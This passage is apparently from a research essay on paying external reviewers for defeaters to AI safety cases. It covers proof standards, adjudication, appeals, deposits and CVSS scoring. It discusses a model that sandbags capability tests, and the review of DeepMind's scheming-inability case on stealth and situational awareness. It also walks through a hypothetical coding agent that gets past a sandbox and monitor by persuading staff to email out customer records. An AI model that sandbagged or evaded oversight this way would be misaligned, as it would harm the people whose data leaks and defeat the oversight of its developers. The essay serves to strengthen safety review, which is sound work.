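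A well-staffed developer, on the other hand, could beat good objections by doing new work. Suppose a reviewer points out that the testers used the March version of the sandbox, and the developer promptly tests the May version and finds it secure. The new test repairs the case, but the reviewer was right about the case she read. To be fair to her, the adjudicator should count an answer against her only if it relies on what the case already contained when she submitted her objection, so she should still be paid here.

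A program could pay reviewers whenever the developer changes the safety case, so that nobody has to judge their arguments. Generative Red Team 2 came close to this by offering $500 for showing that OLMo's model card needed changing, and outsiders can check for a change by comparing two versions. However, this rule would also pay for trivial changes, such as adding the word "modest". A developer who owes money for every correction also has a reason to leave errors alone, or to fix them quietly in the next model's safety case. The rule would work worst for a defeater so serious that the developer abandons the deployment, because nobody would then revise the case and the reviewer would get nothing.

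The cheapest rule to run would pay only when the developer concedes the defeater. It would lead to few mistaken payments, although a developer might concede trivial points to look open-minded. It would fail for defeaters that are embarrassing or expensive to concede. A developer can also concede a doubt without conceding that it undermines the case. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind listed defeaters to its own case and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future.

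The best rule would probably require the reviewer to describe a mechanism or an observed failure and give proof suited to the kind of defeater. The developer could answer from the existing case, and the adjudicator would then decide whether the defeater is more likely than not to hold. The reviewer would also be paid if the developer conceded the point or made a change in response to the submission, but neither would be required for payment. Nobody has tried this on a safety case, so how well it would work is a guess.

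### What proof suits each kind of defeater

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, so the reviewer needs counterexamples, and how many depends on the claim's wording. A single fetched web page disproves "the agent cannot reach the open internet". To rebut "the monitor catches at least 95% of harmful code", the reviewer needs a sample. Suppose she plants 20 harmful programs and the monitor misses five. A monitor with a true catch rate of 95% would miss five or more in only about one in 400 such tests. She also has to report every program she tried, and the programs have to be the kind of code the claim covers.

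To undermine evidence, a reviewer has to find a fault in the method or the data. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, distinguishes insufficient evidence, such as too little testing, from evidence with a gap between it and the claim, such as a test of a previous version. The drone taxonomy gives the example of tests for a maximum safe wind speed that left out turbulent winds. In cases like these, the developer's own test report may contain proof of the fault.

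There is a formula that helps to decide whether such a fault is bad enough. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend the statistician I. J. Good's measure of how well evidence E confirms a claim C:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The numerator is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the denominator is its probability if the claim is false. A large positive logarithm means that the evidence supports the claim, one near zero means that it doesn't support the claim, and a strongly negative one means that it counts against the claim. Suppose the May rebuild replaced every part of the sandbox that mattered. The clean report from March would then be just as likely whether or not the new sandbox leaks, so the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The reviewer has undermined the evidence without showing that anything leaks. She doesn't need actual numbers, since Bloomfield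 and colleagues care more about the comparison than the arithmetic.

For an undercutting defeater, which attacks the inference, the clearest proof is a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, as in the mock company. But Goodenough and colleagues only require the conclusion to be in doubt, and demanding an actual accident would be too much. A realistic scenario should be enough, provided the reviewer checks that the premises stay true in it. If her scenario has the agent sending records out through the package server, then the agent can reach the internet after all, and she has found a rebutting defeater instead. She should still earn the money if she mislabeled it.

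A reviewer can show that some inferences are bad without giving a scenario, because anyone can see the gap by reading the argument. In an example from the drone taxonomy, someone uses the charge consumed by two one-minute flights to conclude that a battery will last for an eight-minute flight.

### Three entries from the DeepMind review

The team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case attached a list of defeaters to a diagram of the argument. They wrote the list as notes for a review, so they had no reason to include everything a claim for payment would need. Still, three of the entries show how much the choice of standard affects whether a defeater counts as substantiated.

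In entry D1.1-1, the reviewers dispute the claim that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. They object that stealth alone could be enough, because the model's prompt might contain the relevant information. This rebutting defeater is damaging because showing that Gemini lacks one ability doesn't rule out severe harm if the other is enough. The reviewers recommend requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacks both.

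The entry describes a credible mechanism but doesn't demonstrate it. Someone with access could try to demonstrate it by telling the model about its deployment and measuring whether it gets better at sabotage. DeepMind might answer that a model able to understand and use such facts *is* situationally aware, so the counterexample fails. That would be hard to refute, because the safety case never precisely defines "basic situational awareness". But DeepMind's tests would then have to cover awareness that comes from the prompt, and the reviewers complain in a separate entry that the tests don't. An adjudicator should let the reviewer redirect her objection to the tests, since she can't be expected to guess a definition that the developer left out.

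Entry D1.1.1.2-1 concerns the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind uses to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind describes the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither a formal threat model nor worked examples in the paper. The closest thing was a short passage asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. An adjudicator can confirm this undermining defeater by reading the paper, so it would qualify under a demonstration rule even though it involves no experiment. The entry also lists ways oversight might fail, such as tired reviewers and blind spots in monitoring, but these are only possibilities and should earn nothing extra without proof.

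Elsewhere in their paper, the reviewers tried to refute the same claim with historical counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike crash qualifies as a counterexample.

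Both were also accidents. DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm and narrow the claim. I doubt this would fix the argument, because if a bad change can get past ordinary checks by accident, a saboteur could get one through the same way. As worded, the claim doesn't mention intent, so CrowdStrike should count against it.

Entry D1.2.2-2 suggests in a single sentence that the threshold pass rate in the tests of situational awareness may be too low because DeepMind set it arbitrarily. The entry doesn't give the threshold, propose a better one or explain how a different threshold would change the result. It's also unclear whether a low threshold would weaken the safety argument. If a model counts as aware once its pass rate exceeds the threshold, a low threshold errs on the side of caution. To substantiate this defeater, a reviewer would have to show that DeepMind gave no good reason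 for its figure and that Gemini's result would change under a defensible one. As written, the entry should earn no payment under any standard that requires proof.

None of this would have mattered if payment had depended on DeepMind answering, changing its case or conceding, because the review had only one round and DeepMind did not have to respond.

### Defeater Cards and a minimum submission

An adjudicator can't apply any standard without knowing exactly what the reviewer is claiming. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several published defeaters basically amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a template, the Defeater Card, to make people explain how the failure might happen and what it would affect.

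Apart from identifying details such as date, version and status, the card has fields under six questions:

- What? The node under attack, a description of the defeater and its source.
- Why? The rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity.
- Who? The expertise of the people who found it, and any automated tools they used.
- When? The event that triggers the defeater, how often it occurs and the stage of the system's life.
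- Where? The component and the operating conditions.
- How? Monitoring and fixes, how reliable the fixes are, their limitations and the risks that remain.

The fields come from a survey of 46 papers, including some about documenting AI models and software requirements. Two of the researchers coded the papers independently and reconciled their results, and the team derived 16 criteria. Under these criteria, a defeater should come with its premises and assumptions, and the record should keep the whole exchange of challenges and replies, since a rejected argument can be as informative as a successful one.

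One of the paper's two completed cards concerns a circuit made of DNA strands that is supposed to register the order in which its inputs arrive. Its timing tolerances came from idealised conditions, but the timing drifted in the laboratory, consistently across three independent runs. These runs are good proof because another laboratory could repeat them.

The other card is about a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The safety case includes the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards, partly because it combines several kinds of sensor. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, and the drone then wavers between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. On two of eight test flights this delayed evasive manoeuvres by more than 1.5 seconds, which supposedly violated a requirement to act within two seconds. An adjudicator would have to send this back with questions.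 A delay of 1.6 seconds is within a two-second limit, unless it comes on top of the normal reaction time. The card also gives a frequency of 15% in 100 missions, with no explanation of how this relates to the two flights in eight. The form makes these gaps easy to spot, but its inventors still left them in this card.

Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards covering seven systems, but they leave user studies to future work. There is therefore no evidence yet that the cards help people find better defeaters or judge them more consistently. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out or misclassify defeaters to make a safety case look robust. Paid reviewers would instead be tempted to submit trivial objections with carefully completed forms.

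The full card has about two dozen fields, and a reviewer claiming a payment could do without most of them. She is not responsible for the fix, and the adjudicator can rate the severity. Six items would probably be enough. For the objection about the coding agent's messages, they might read:

- Node and version: the step from subclaims A and B to the top claim, in the case dated 1 June.
- Kind and counterclaim: undercutting. The agent can get customer records out of the company even if both subclaims are true.
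- Mechanism or observation: the agent messages members of staff and persuades them to email the records.
- Proof: a trial in a mock company in which two of ten people sent the records, with full transcripts and logs showing that the sandbox and monitor worked.
- Assumptions: real staff can email files to outside addresses, and nobody screens the agent's messages.
- What would answer it: a mail filter that blocks customer records, or a similar trial with real staff in which nobody complies.

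The card has no field for what would answer a defeater. It should have one when reviewers are paid per defeater, because filling it in forces the reviewer to make a claim that could turn out to be wrong. A reviewer who can't say what would answer her objection has probably written another version of "Unless it doesn't work".

### Doubts that nobody can test yet

A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of its dangerous abilities. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers complain that it neither argued that sandbagging was absent nor used any technique to reduce the risk. They add that the tests of situational awareness only record what the model did, such as whether it edited a configuration file, so a model that lacks awareness would get the same score as one that has it but chooses not to act. A reviewer can't show that Gemini is sandbagging, and DeepMind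 can't easily rule it out.

Rare failures are also very hard to test for. The reviewers write that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing the system from outside. Part of the difficulty is the number of trials required. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. For one in a billion, that means about three billion trials, all representative of real use.

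If reviewers had to demonstrate a defeater to be paid, they would earn nothing for raising doubts like these, even though these may be the most important ones. But if describing a credible mechanism were enough to be paid, a reviewer could submit the same paragraph about sandbagging against every safety case that relies on tests.

A reviewer can substantiate a doubt about the model by turning it into a doubt about the argument that someone can check. A reviewer who writes only "the model may be sandbagging" should be paid nothing. But suppose the reviewer writes that the developer's only evidence that the model cannot do something is poor test results, and that the developer reports no attempt to detect sandbagging. An adjudicator can verify this by reading the case. The developer could respond by looking for signs of sandbagging, or by weakening "the model cannot do this" to "the model did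 not do this in our tests". Either would bring the claim closer to what the evidence supports, although the model might still be sandbagging.

Doubts that nobody can convert in this way could go on a dated register. The Defeater Card has a field for triggering events, which is partly meant for speculative defeaters. According to Gohar and colleagues, current methods typically provide no way to revisit these defeaters when conditions change. A reviewer could register a doubt and collect payment if somebody confirms it within, say, three years. The entries would have to be as specific as any other submission, or people would register many vague predictions. The developer would also have to set the money aside, because few reviewers will wait three years for a payment that is only promised.

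### Evidence the developer withholds

Sometimes a reviewer can't test a doubt because the developer has the relevant evidence but won't release it. The DeepMind reviewers accept that the developer may have legitimate reasons, such as security. They recommend that the developer state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted outside reviewers controlled access.

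Payment rules could give developers a reason to follow this advice. If a safety case leaves out evidence, the reviewer should be free to treat that evidence as missing, and she should keep her payment even if the developer produces it later. DeepMind may have had detailed threat modelling about oversight in its files, but its published argument didn't include any.

If the developer declares the evidence but keeps it confidential, the reviewer can specify what it would have to contain for the claim to hold. For the sandbox report, she might write that the testers must have used the May version. The adjudicator then checks the report, and she is paid if the testers didn't use that version. METR's checklist of assumptions worked similarly, and led Anthropic to find a problem that METR could not have seen from outside. If the developer won't show the evidence to the adjudicator either, the adjudicator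 should treat it as absent.

This invites guessing, because a reviewer could list twenty things that might be wrong with a secret report and hope that one of them is right. A limit of two or three such queries for each withheld item would make her choose the most likely ones. Developers may also object that some evidence, such as the details of a test involving biological weapons, is too dangerous to show to any outsider. They may be right, but outsiders would then have to trust the conclusion, and a safety case is supposed to give them a reason to believe it.

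## Who should decide whether a defeater holds?

Someone has to apply the standard of proof, however clear it is, and many objections to a safety argument call for judgement. Possible adjudicators differ in how much information they can access, how much they understand, and whether they would gain more by paying for a bad objection or by rejecting a good one.

| Adjudicator | Access to evidence | Expertise | Interest in the outcome | Route of appeal |
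|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the system best | Saves money and rework by rejecting | None, unless the rules create one |
| Independent panel | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Organisers can match members to the subject | Depends on who appoints and pays the members | A second panel |
| Bounty platform's staff | The submission and whatever the developer shares | Strong on security, weaker on safety arguments | The platform needs developers as customers and may earn a fee on payouts | Mediation or a committee |
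| Regulator | Can demand evidence if the law allows it | Strong in older industries, thinner in AI | No stake in the reward, but fears blame for accidents | The courts |
| Language model | Whatever somebody puts in the prompt | Broad but uneven | Its maker may be the developer or a competitor | A human adjudicator |

The developer has the best access for judging defeaters, but also the worst incentives. It may be tempted to reject valid defeaters to avoid paying, but it can also become stricter when no reward is at stake. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Later that year, during a flood of reports, they tightened their criteria for a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it now treats more of the unlikely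 problems as ordinary bugs. That may well be sensible, but an overworked AI developer could become stricter about objections to its own safety case in the same way, and outsiders might never find out.

Curl has a partial remedy for this. According to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), reporters have had to file low- and medium-severity problems publicly since 26 October, and only serious ones stay private. Anyone can read a minor report and dispute the maintainers' verdict. A developer could do the same with most objections to a safety case, keeping private only those that would help an attacker.

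Traditionally, regulators decide whether a defeater holds. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which the developer prepares and checks the assurance case and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. It also describes why the authority's job is hard. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, and its authors tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Reviewers who have to extract the argument from all this material may comment on the presentation rather than the reasoning.

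Ruling on one defeater is easier, because the person submitting it has already named the node and explained what is wrong with it. Still, having a regulator settle hundreds of claims worth a few thousand dollars each would be slow and expensive. It would make more sense to send the regulator the confirmed defeaters, since they bear on whether the developer should deploy the system.

That leaves an independent panel as the best choice for most rulings, provided the developer can't quietly control it. Panel members who depend on the developer for reappointment will learn not to uphold too many objections. The developer and the reviewers could each strike names from a list of candidates. The developer could also pay the whole reward fund to a third party before the review begins, with any leftover money going to the next review. The developer would then save no money on the current review if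 the panel rejected a good objection, although it would still have a flawed case to defend.

### Appeals where findings already earn money

Bounty platforms already handle disputes over payment. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, runs its bounty through the platform HackerOne. In GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, support staff tell unhappy researchers that support can't override a decision, and that HackerOne offers mediation when a researcher and the staff who assess reports can't agree. Mediation is cheap, but a mediator can only help the two sides agree, so a developer can still refuse to pay.

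The company Sherlock runs security reviews of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Under its *Dispute Resolution* rules for bounties, a Sherlock employee first decides whether a report is valid and how much the customer owes. If either side disagrees, it can negotiate for up to 14 days under Sherlock's supervision or pay $1,000 to take the case to a committee of seven. The committee has a week to decide, and at least four members must agree. Either side can then pay about $15,000 to appeal to an outside service that the prediction market Polymarket also uses for disputed bets. Sherlock's *Platform Rules* bind both the researcher and the customer to the result.

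Sherlock says it offers the two further levels because its own judge may be biased, since it makes money only when a customer pays for a bug. This would push the judge towards paying, whereas a developer would be biased against paying. A platform that earned a flat fee from developers would instead want to keep them happy.

The fees determine who has reason to appeal. A researcher who expects a $10,000 reward should pay $1,000 to appeal if she thinks her chance of winning is better than one in ten, but she should never pay that for a $500 reward. Nobody would pay $15,000 just to recover $10,000, though a developer might pay it over a small reward to avoid a precedent. These calculations assume that the winner's fee isn't refunded, since Sherlock's rules don't mention a refund. So a scheme for defeaters should set its appeal fee as a share of the disputed reward and return it when the appeal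 succeeds.

Sherlock also used to run audit contests, in which many researchers searched the same code for a fixed period. By October 2026, its documentation listed the contests as deprecated. Their replacement, Audit Engine, combines human researchers with AI tools and, according to Sherlock, brings all their submissions into one system for judging. The old contest rules are still worth studying because judges had to reach hundreds of verdicts in days under them.

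Sherlock's *Judging* describes four stages. First, a group of judges with good track records went through every submission, 100 a day. A lead judge then ruled on the controversial ones and had to explain each ruling in writing. Researchers then had 24 hours to contest a result, and gave up part of their Signal Score, a measure of reputation, to do so. (In another version of the rules, Sherlock's *How it Works for Protocols*, they staked a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.) Finally, the lead judge reconsidered the contested rulings while a member of Sherlock's staff watched and overturned only clear mistakes. In the later stages, Sherlock normally allowed each participant one comment per issue, which kept the arguments short.

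The lead judge's pay also depended on accuracy. According to Sherlock's *The Lead Judge's Role*, the company cut the judge's fee by ten times the percentage of all submissions whose verdict changed on appeal, so two successful appeals among 200 submissions would cost the judge 10%. The penalty encourages careful first decisions, but it also gives the judge a reason to resist every appeal. Under the rules that included this penalty, the lead judge could only comment on appeals, and Sherlock decided them. Combining the penalty with the four-stage process, where judges reconsidered their own rulings, would be a mistake.

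Sherlock doesn't seem to have published how often appeals succeeded, and the figure of two in 200 is an invented illustration. The company claims that its first group of judges often got 90% of submissions right within a day, but gives no data. A low rate of successful appeals would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that the first rulings were good or that the second judge was deferential. A new scheme could check its first rulings by sending a random sample of uncontested ones to a second panel that doesn't know the first verdict.

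The written explanations are probably the best feature to copy for safety cases, and the 24-hour deadline is probably the worst, because an objection about whether an AI model needs stealth to cause severe harm may take days to think through.

### How well reviewers agree

If two competent adjudicators would often give opposite verdicts on the same defeater, whether a reviewer gets paid depends partly on chance. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with human reviewers of safety arguments, and the nearest figure comes from a study of a different subject.

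In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Lutz and two colleagues asked GPT-3.5, then already an old model, to find defeaters for claims from two assurance cases. One covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a drone's battery. Human analysts had listed 103 defeaters for the collider and 20 for the battery. Two of the researchers independently compared the model's answers with these lists and sorted the known defeaters into complete matches, partial matches and misses. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

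However, they were judging whether two sentences express the same doubt. Judging whether the doubt is right is harder, so 0.81 is probably an optimistic estimate of how well adjudicators might agree. Experience in software security suggests that even one experienced judge can waver on a borderline case. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* that on a Friday in April he confirmed a report as a vulnerability, then changed his mind and called it just a bug.

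There is some evidence on language models as reviewers, but it is already dated. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including one for a painkiller infusion pump. Each model scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (hopeless) on four criteria, including whether the argument withstands criticism. The researchers tried three prompt styles and ran everything five times, producing 960 reviews.

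The models' average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their individual scores hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same measure for more than two judges, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. On the criterion about withstanding criticism, it was −0.15 with a bare prompt and 0.15 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

Fleiss' kappa exaggerates the disagreement. It treats a 2 and a 3 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, and it tends to be low when most scores fall in the middle of the scale. The models were also grading whole cases instead of ruling on specific objections.

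The reviews are more informative than the scores. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's safety case gave no argument or evidence for its claim to have dealt with overinfusion, which is the sort of gap a reviewer should find. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as parts of the case that didn't exist. One researcher rated all 960 reviews without an answer key, so even the favourable results depend on one person's opinion. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so somebody should repeat the study with those.

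Finding defeaters has been easier for models than judging them. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third, with no information about the systems beyond the claims. It also produced five plausible new ones for the drone, including interference from birds, which do attack drones. It did worst on doubts about unstated assumptions. For example, none of its defeaters raised the possibility that the 10 MHz signal monitored by the collider's safety system is the wrong one to monitor.

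It also produced redundant and far-fetched doubts, such as ones about budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't say how many, and that number may matter more to an adjudicator than the number of hits.

### A flood of accurate but unimportant reports

Curl's bug bounty shows how reports that take little effort to produce can burden the people who judge them. The bounty began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, over 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share fell below 5% in 2025, largely because people were submitting fabricated reports generated by language models. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, and none was a vulnerability. The maintainers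 ended the bounty on 31 January.

Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of why people sent rubbish reports, but his own evidence is mixed. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. When the invented reports disappeared in the spring, other projects noticed the same change. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes it mainly to better AI tools.

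Reports then increased, although curl no longer paid for them. By May the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures from Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that recent reports are typically accurate and that all of the hundreds submitted in the last few months involved AI. He adds that neither AI tools nor human reporters can reliably tell a bug from a vulnerability or rate its severity.

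A batch from November shows how large this gap can be. Anthropic runs a free service that scans open-source programs for security holes, and it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers' verdicts were:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not even bugs.
- One was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

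So 41 of the 45 reports identified something real, but only five identified what they claimed to. Curl's stricter definition accounts for some of the difference, but a smaller batch showed a similar pattern. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, and raised 22 issues. As Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability a week later.

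Safety cases would probably attract the same kind of submission. A language model can easily find true statements about a safety case that sound like defeaters, such as that there were few testers or that a definition is loose. The adjudicator then has to work out whether each one weakens the claim. For curl, this kind of assessment takes "hours to days per issue", and longer for better reports, according to Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). His team can often run an AI-supplied program that triggers the bug, but an objection to an inference usually can't be checked by running a program.

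Language models could take over some of this work without deciding anyone's payment. A model could check that a submission names a real node, quotes it correctly and includes the required proof, and send it back if not. It could also write a short summary, since Stenberg's most persistent complaint is the length of the reports. It shouldn't reject anything on the merits, because GPT-3.5 was weak on unstated assumptions, and objections to those are among the most valuable a reviewer can make. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but that needs to be tested.

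A model also shouldn't rule alone because reviewers who knew which model was used could test hundreds of drafts on it and submit the one it rated highest. Developers could do the same with their replies. And if the model came from the company whose safety case was under review, few outsiders would trust its rulings.

Two panel members could judge each submission separately, with a third deciding if they disagree. This would cost more than using a single judge, but it would also provide the missing figures on how often human judges agree. The organisers could secretly include a few objections they know are baseless and measure what share the panel accepts. That share also determines how much a dishonest reviewer can earn.

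### What a deposit does

Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to submit a claim. Let a be the chance that the adjudicator accepts it, R the reward, d a deposit that she loses if the adjudicator rejects it, and c the cost of preparing it. Submitting pays, on average, when

aR − (1 − a)d > c

If a baseless claim has a 10% chance of acceptance, a reward of $10,000 and a cost of $100, its expected gain without a deposit is 0.1 × $10,000 − $100 = $900. Somebody who submitted a hundred such claims could expect to make $90,000, and the adjudicators would have to read all of them. A $1,000 deposit adds an expected loss of 0.9 × $1,000 = $900, which reduces the expected gain to zero, and any larger deposit makes it negative.

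A more accurate adjudicator can also remove the expected gain from a baseless claim. If such a claim had a 1% chance of acceptance instead of 10%, the expected gain would be zero without any deposit, but only if the claim cost $100 to prepare. If a language model could write it for $1, the expected gain would be $99, and a $100 deposit would be needed to cancel it. Accurate adjudication therefore keeps the deposit small but doesn't make it unnecessary.

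Suppose an honest reviewer thinks she has found a real defeater, and it has a 70% chance of being accepted. Her expected loss from the $1,000 deposit is $300, against an expected reward of $7,000. That risk is tolerable if she has savings.

A reviewer with $1,200 in the bank would have $200 left if her objection were rejected and she lost her $1,000 deposit. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. On that assumption, and ignoring the cost of preparation, she should submit only if her chance of acceptance is above about 45%, while a reviewer with $100,000 should submit at anything above about 10%. If both had the same evidence and a 30% chance of being upheld, only the richer reviewer would submit. Somebody with $800 couldn't pay the deposit, however good her objection was. A dishonest firm with plenty of money could treat lost deposits as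 a business expense whenever the odds were good enough.

A flat deposit also discourages small findings. If a defeater earns $500 and has the same $100 cost, even a rich reviewer needs a 73% chance of acceptance to break even with a $1,000 deposit. If the deposit were a tenth of the reward, or $50, she would need a 27% chance.

Stenberg considered charging a small fee to submit reports to curl, but decided that dropping the bounty was better. International payments and refunds would create work for the maintainers, and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. He didn't rule out a fee in the future. A fee would be harsher than a deposit of the same size, because people with good reports would lose it too.

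Curl used shame as a penalty instead, banning and publicly ridiculing people who sent in invented reports. One of them says this ruined their career, which seems a harsh penalty for a bad bug report. Staking reputation, as in Sherlock's contests, is gentler and needs no cash, but newcomers have no reputation to stake.

The better fix is for the panel to keep the deposit only when a rejected objection is baseless, meaning that the reviewer invented it or ignored an answer already in the case. The panel could return the deposit whenever the objection was specific, honest and supported by some evidence. Sherlock's bounty rules make one such distinction, since a researcher who reports a publicly known bug never gets the deposit back. If the panel found only one in ten of the honest reviewer's rejected objections baseless, her expected loss would fall from $300 to $30.

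She would still need $1,000 upfront. The scheme could waive the deposit for a first submission and for anyone who has already had a defeater confirmed, as long as it checked identities so that nobody could claim the first-submission waiver twice. Forfeited deposits shouldn't go to the developer or the panel, because either would then profit from rejections. The money could instead pay the deposits of reviewers who can't afford their own.

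## What can vulnerability severity scores contribute?

Once an adjudicator upholds a defeater, somebody has to rate its severity, because the payment depends on it. People in computer security rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A scheme for defeaters could copy the way CVSS splits one judgement into separate questions and records the answers. The scores themselves would be of little use, because they describe what an attacker could do to a system, and a gap in an argument may not give an attacker anything to exploit.

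FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains CVSS. The current version is 4.0, but version 3.1 is easier to explain because anyone can calculate its scores by hand. The best study of whether analysts agree on scores also used 3.1.

### Scoring a small leak

The core of CVSS is the Base metrics, which cover the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. Version 3.1 has eight of these metrics. In one real flaw, a Cisco product's web interface shows anyone who connects which version of the web server it runs. Security people call this banner disclosure. It does no damage on its own, but it helps an attacker look up known holes in that version.

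NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, publishes Base scores for known flaws. Its answers for this one were:

| Metric | Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How far away can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No (Low) | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
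| User Interaction | Does anybody else have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope | Can the damage cross into a part of the system with separate access controls? | No | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much information leaks? | Some (Low) | 0.22 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Nothing | 0 |
| Availability | How much can the attacker shut down? | Nothing | 0 |

The last three answers give the impact:

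Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 1.41

The first four give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The score is the sum rounded up to one decimal place, or 5.3. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from how easy the leak is to exploit, and the rest from the harm it does.

FIRST divides the scale into None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). The banner is therefore a Medium flaw, but that rating depends heavily on how an analyst judges the loss of confidentiality. If she decides that a version number isn't confidential, the impact is zero and the formula sets the whole score to zero. If she rates the leak as High, the score is 7.5.

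Two optional groups of metrics adjust the Base score. The Temporal metrics record whether working attack code exists, whether there is a fix, and how well confirmed the report is. The Environmental metrics cover a particular organisation's circumstances, such as its protections and how much a leak or an outage would harm it.

To set constants like 6.42, a FIRST committee used its judgement to sort real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands. The committee accepted errors of up to half a point. A score of 8 therefore doesn't mean twice as much damage as a score of 4, and a developer who paid $1,000 per point would be treating expert opinion as a measurement.

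### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) drops the formula and relies on expert judgement more openly. The committee sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets. Each set combines:

- three levels for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw
- two for how difficult the attack is
- five for damage to the flawed system, including how much its owner depends on it
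- three for damage to other systems
- three for whether anyone has exploited the flaw yet

These combine into 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. Experts compared examples from the sets, and the committee used these comparisons to rank all 270 from least to most severe. Experts then chose where each severity band begins in the ranking, keeping the bands compatible with older versions. To score a flaw, a calculator looks up its set in a table and subtracts a little if some answers are milder than the worst in that set.

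Some of the questions changed too. Analysts now rate damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems separately, instead of answering the Scope question. User Interaction now has a middle answer, "Passive", for victims who only do something ordinary like opening a web page. The Temporal group is now called Threat and has only one metric, which covers known attacks and attack code. A new Supplemental group records extra facts, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, without affecting the score.

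A new version of a severity scale can change a flaw's rating even though the flaw hasn't changed. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores a flaw that lets an attacker plant a malicious file on a Windows machine. The flaw gets 7.3 (High) under version 3.1 and 5.4 (Medium) under version 4.0. Anyone who ties payments to a scale should commit to one version before the review starts.

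### How often analysts agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. The researchers first asked experienced analysts which metrics cause arguments, and focused on three of those metrics. They then randomly split the participants into two groups, and each person scored four vulnerabilities from short written descriptions.

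Participants agreed least on Scope, the metric for whether a flaw's damage stays within one security boundary. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants said the damage stayed within one boundary and 40% said it didn't. One participant said that asking ten people about Scope was like tossing ten coins. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was below 0.1 for all five flaws.

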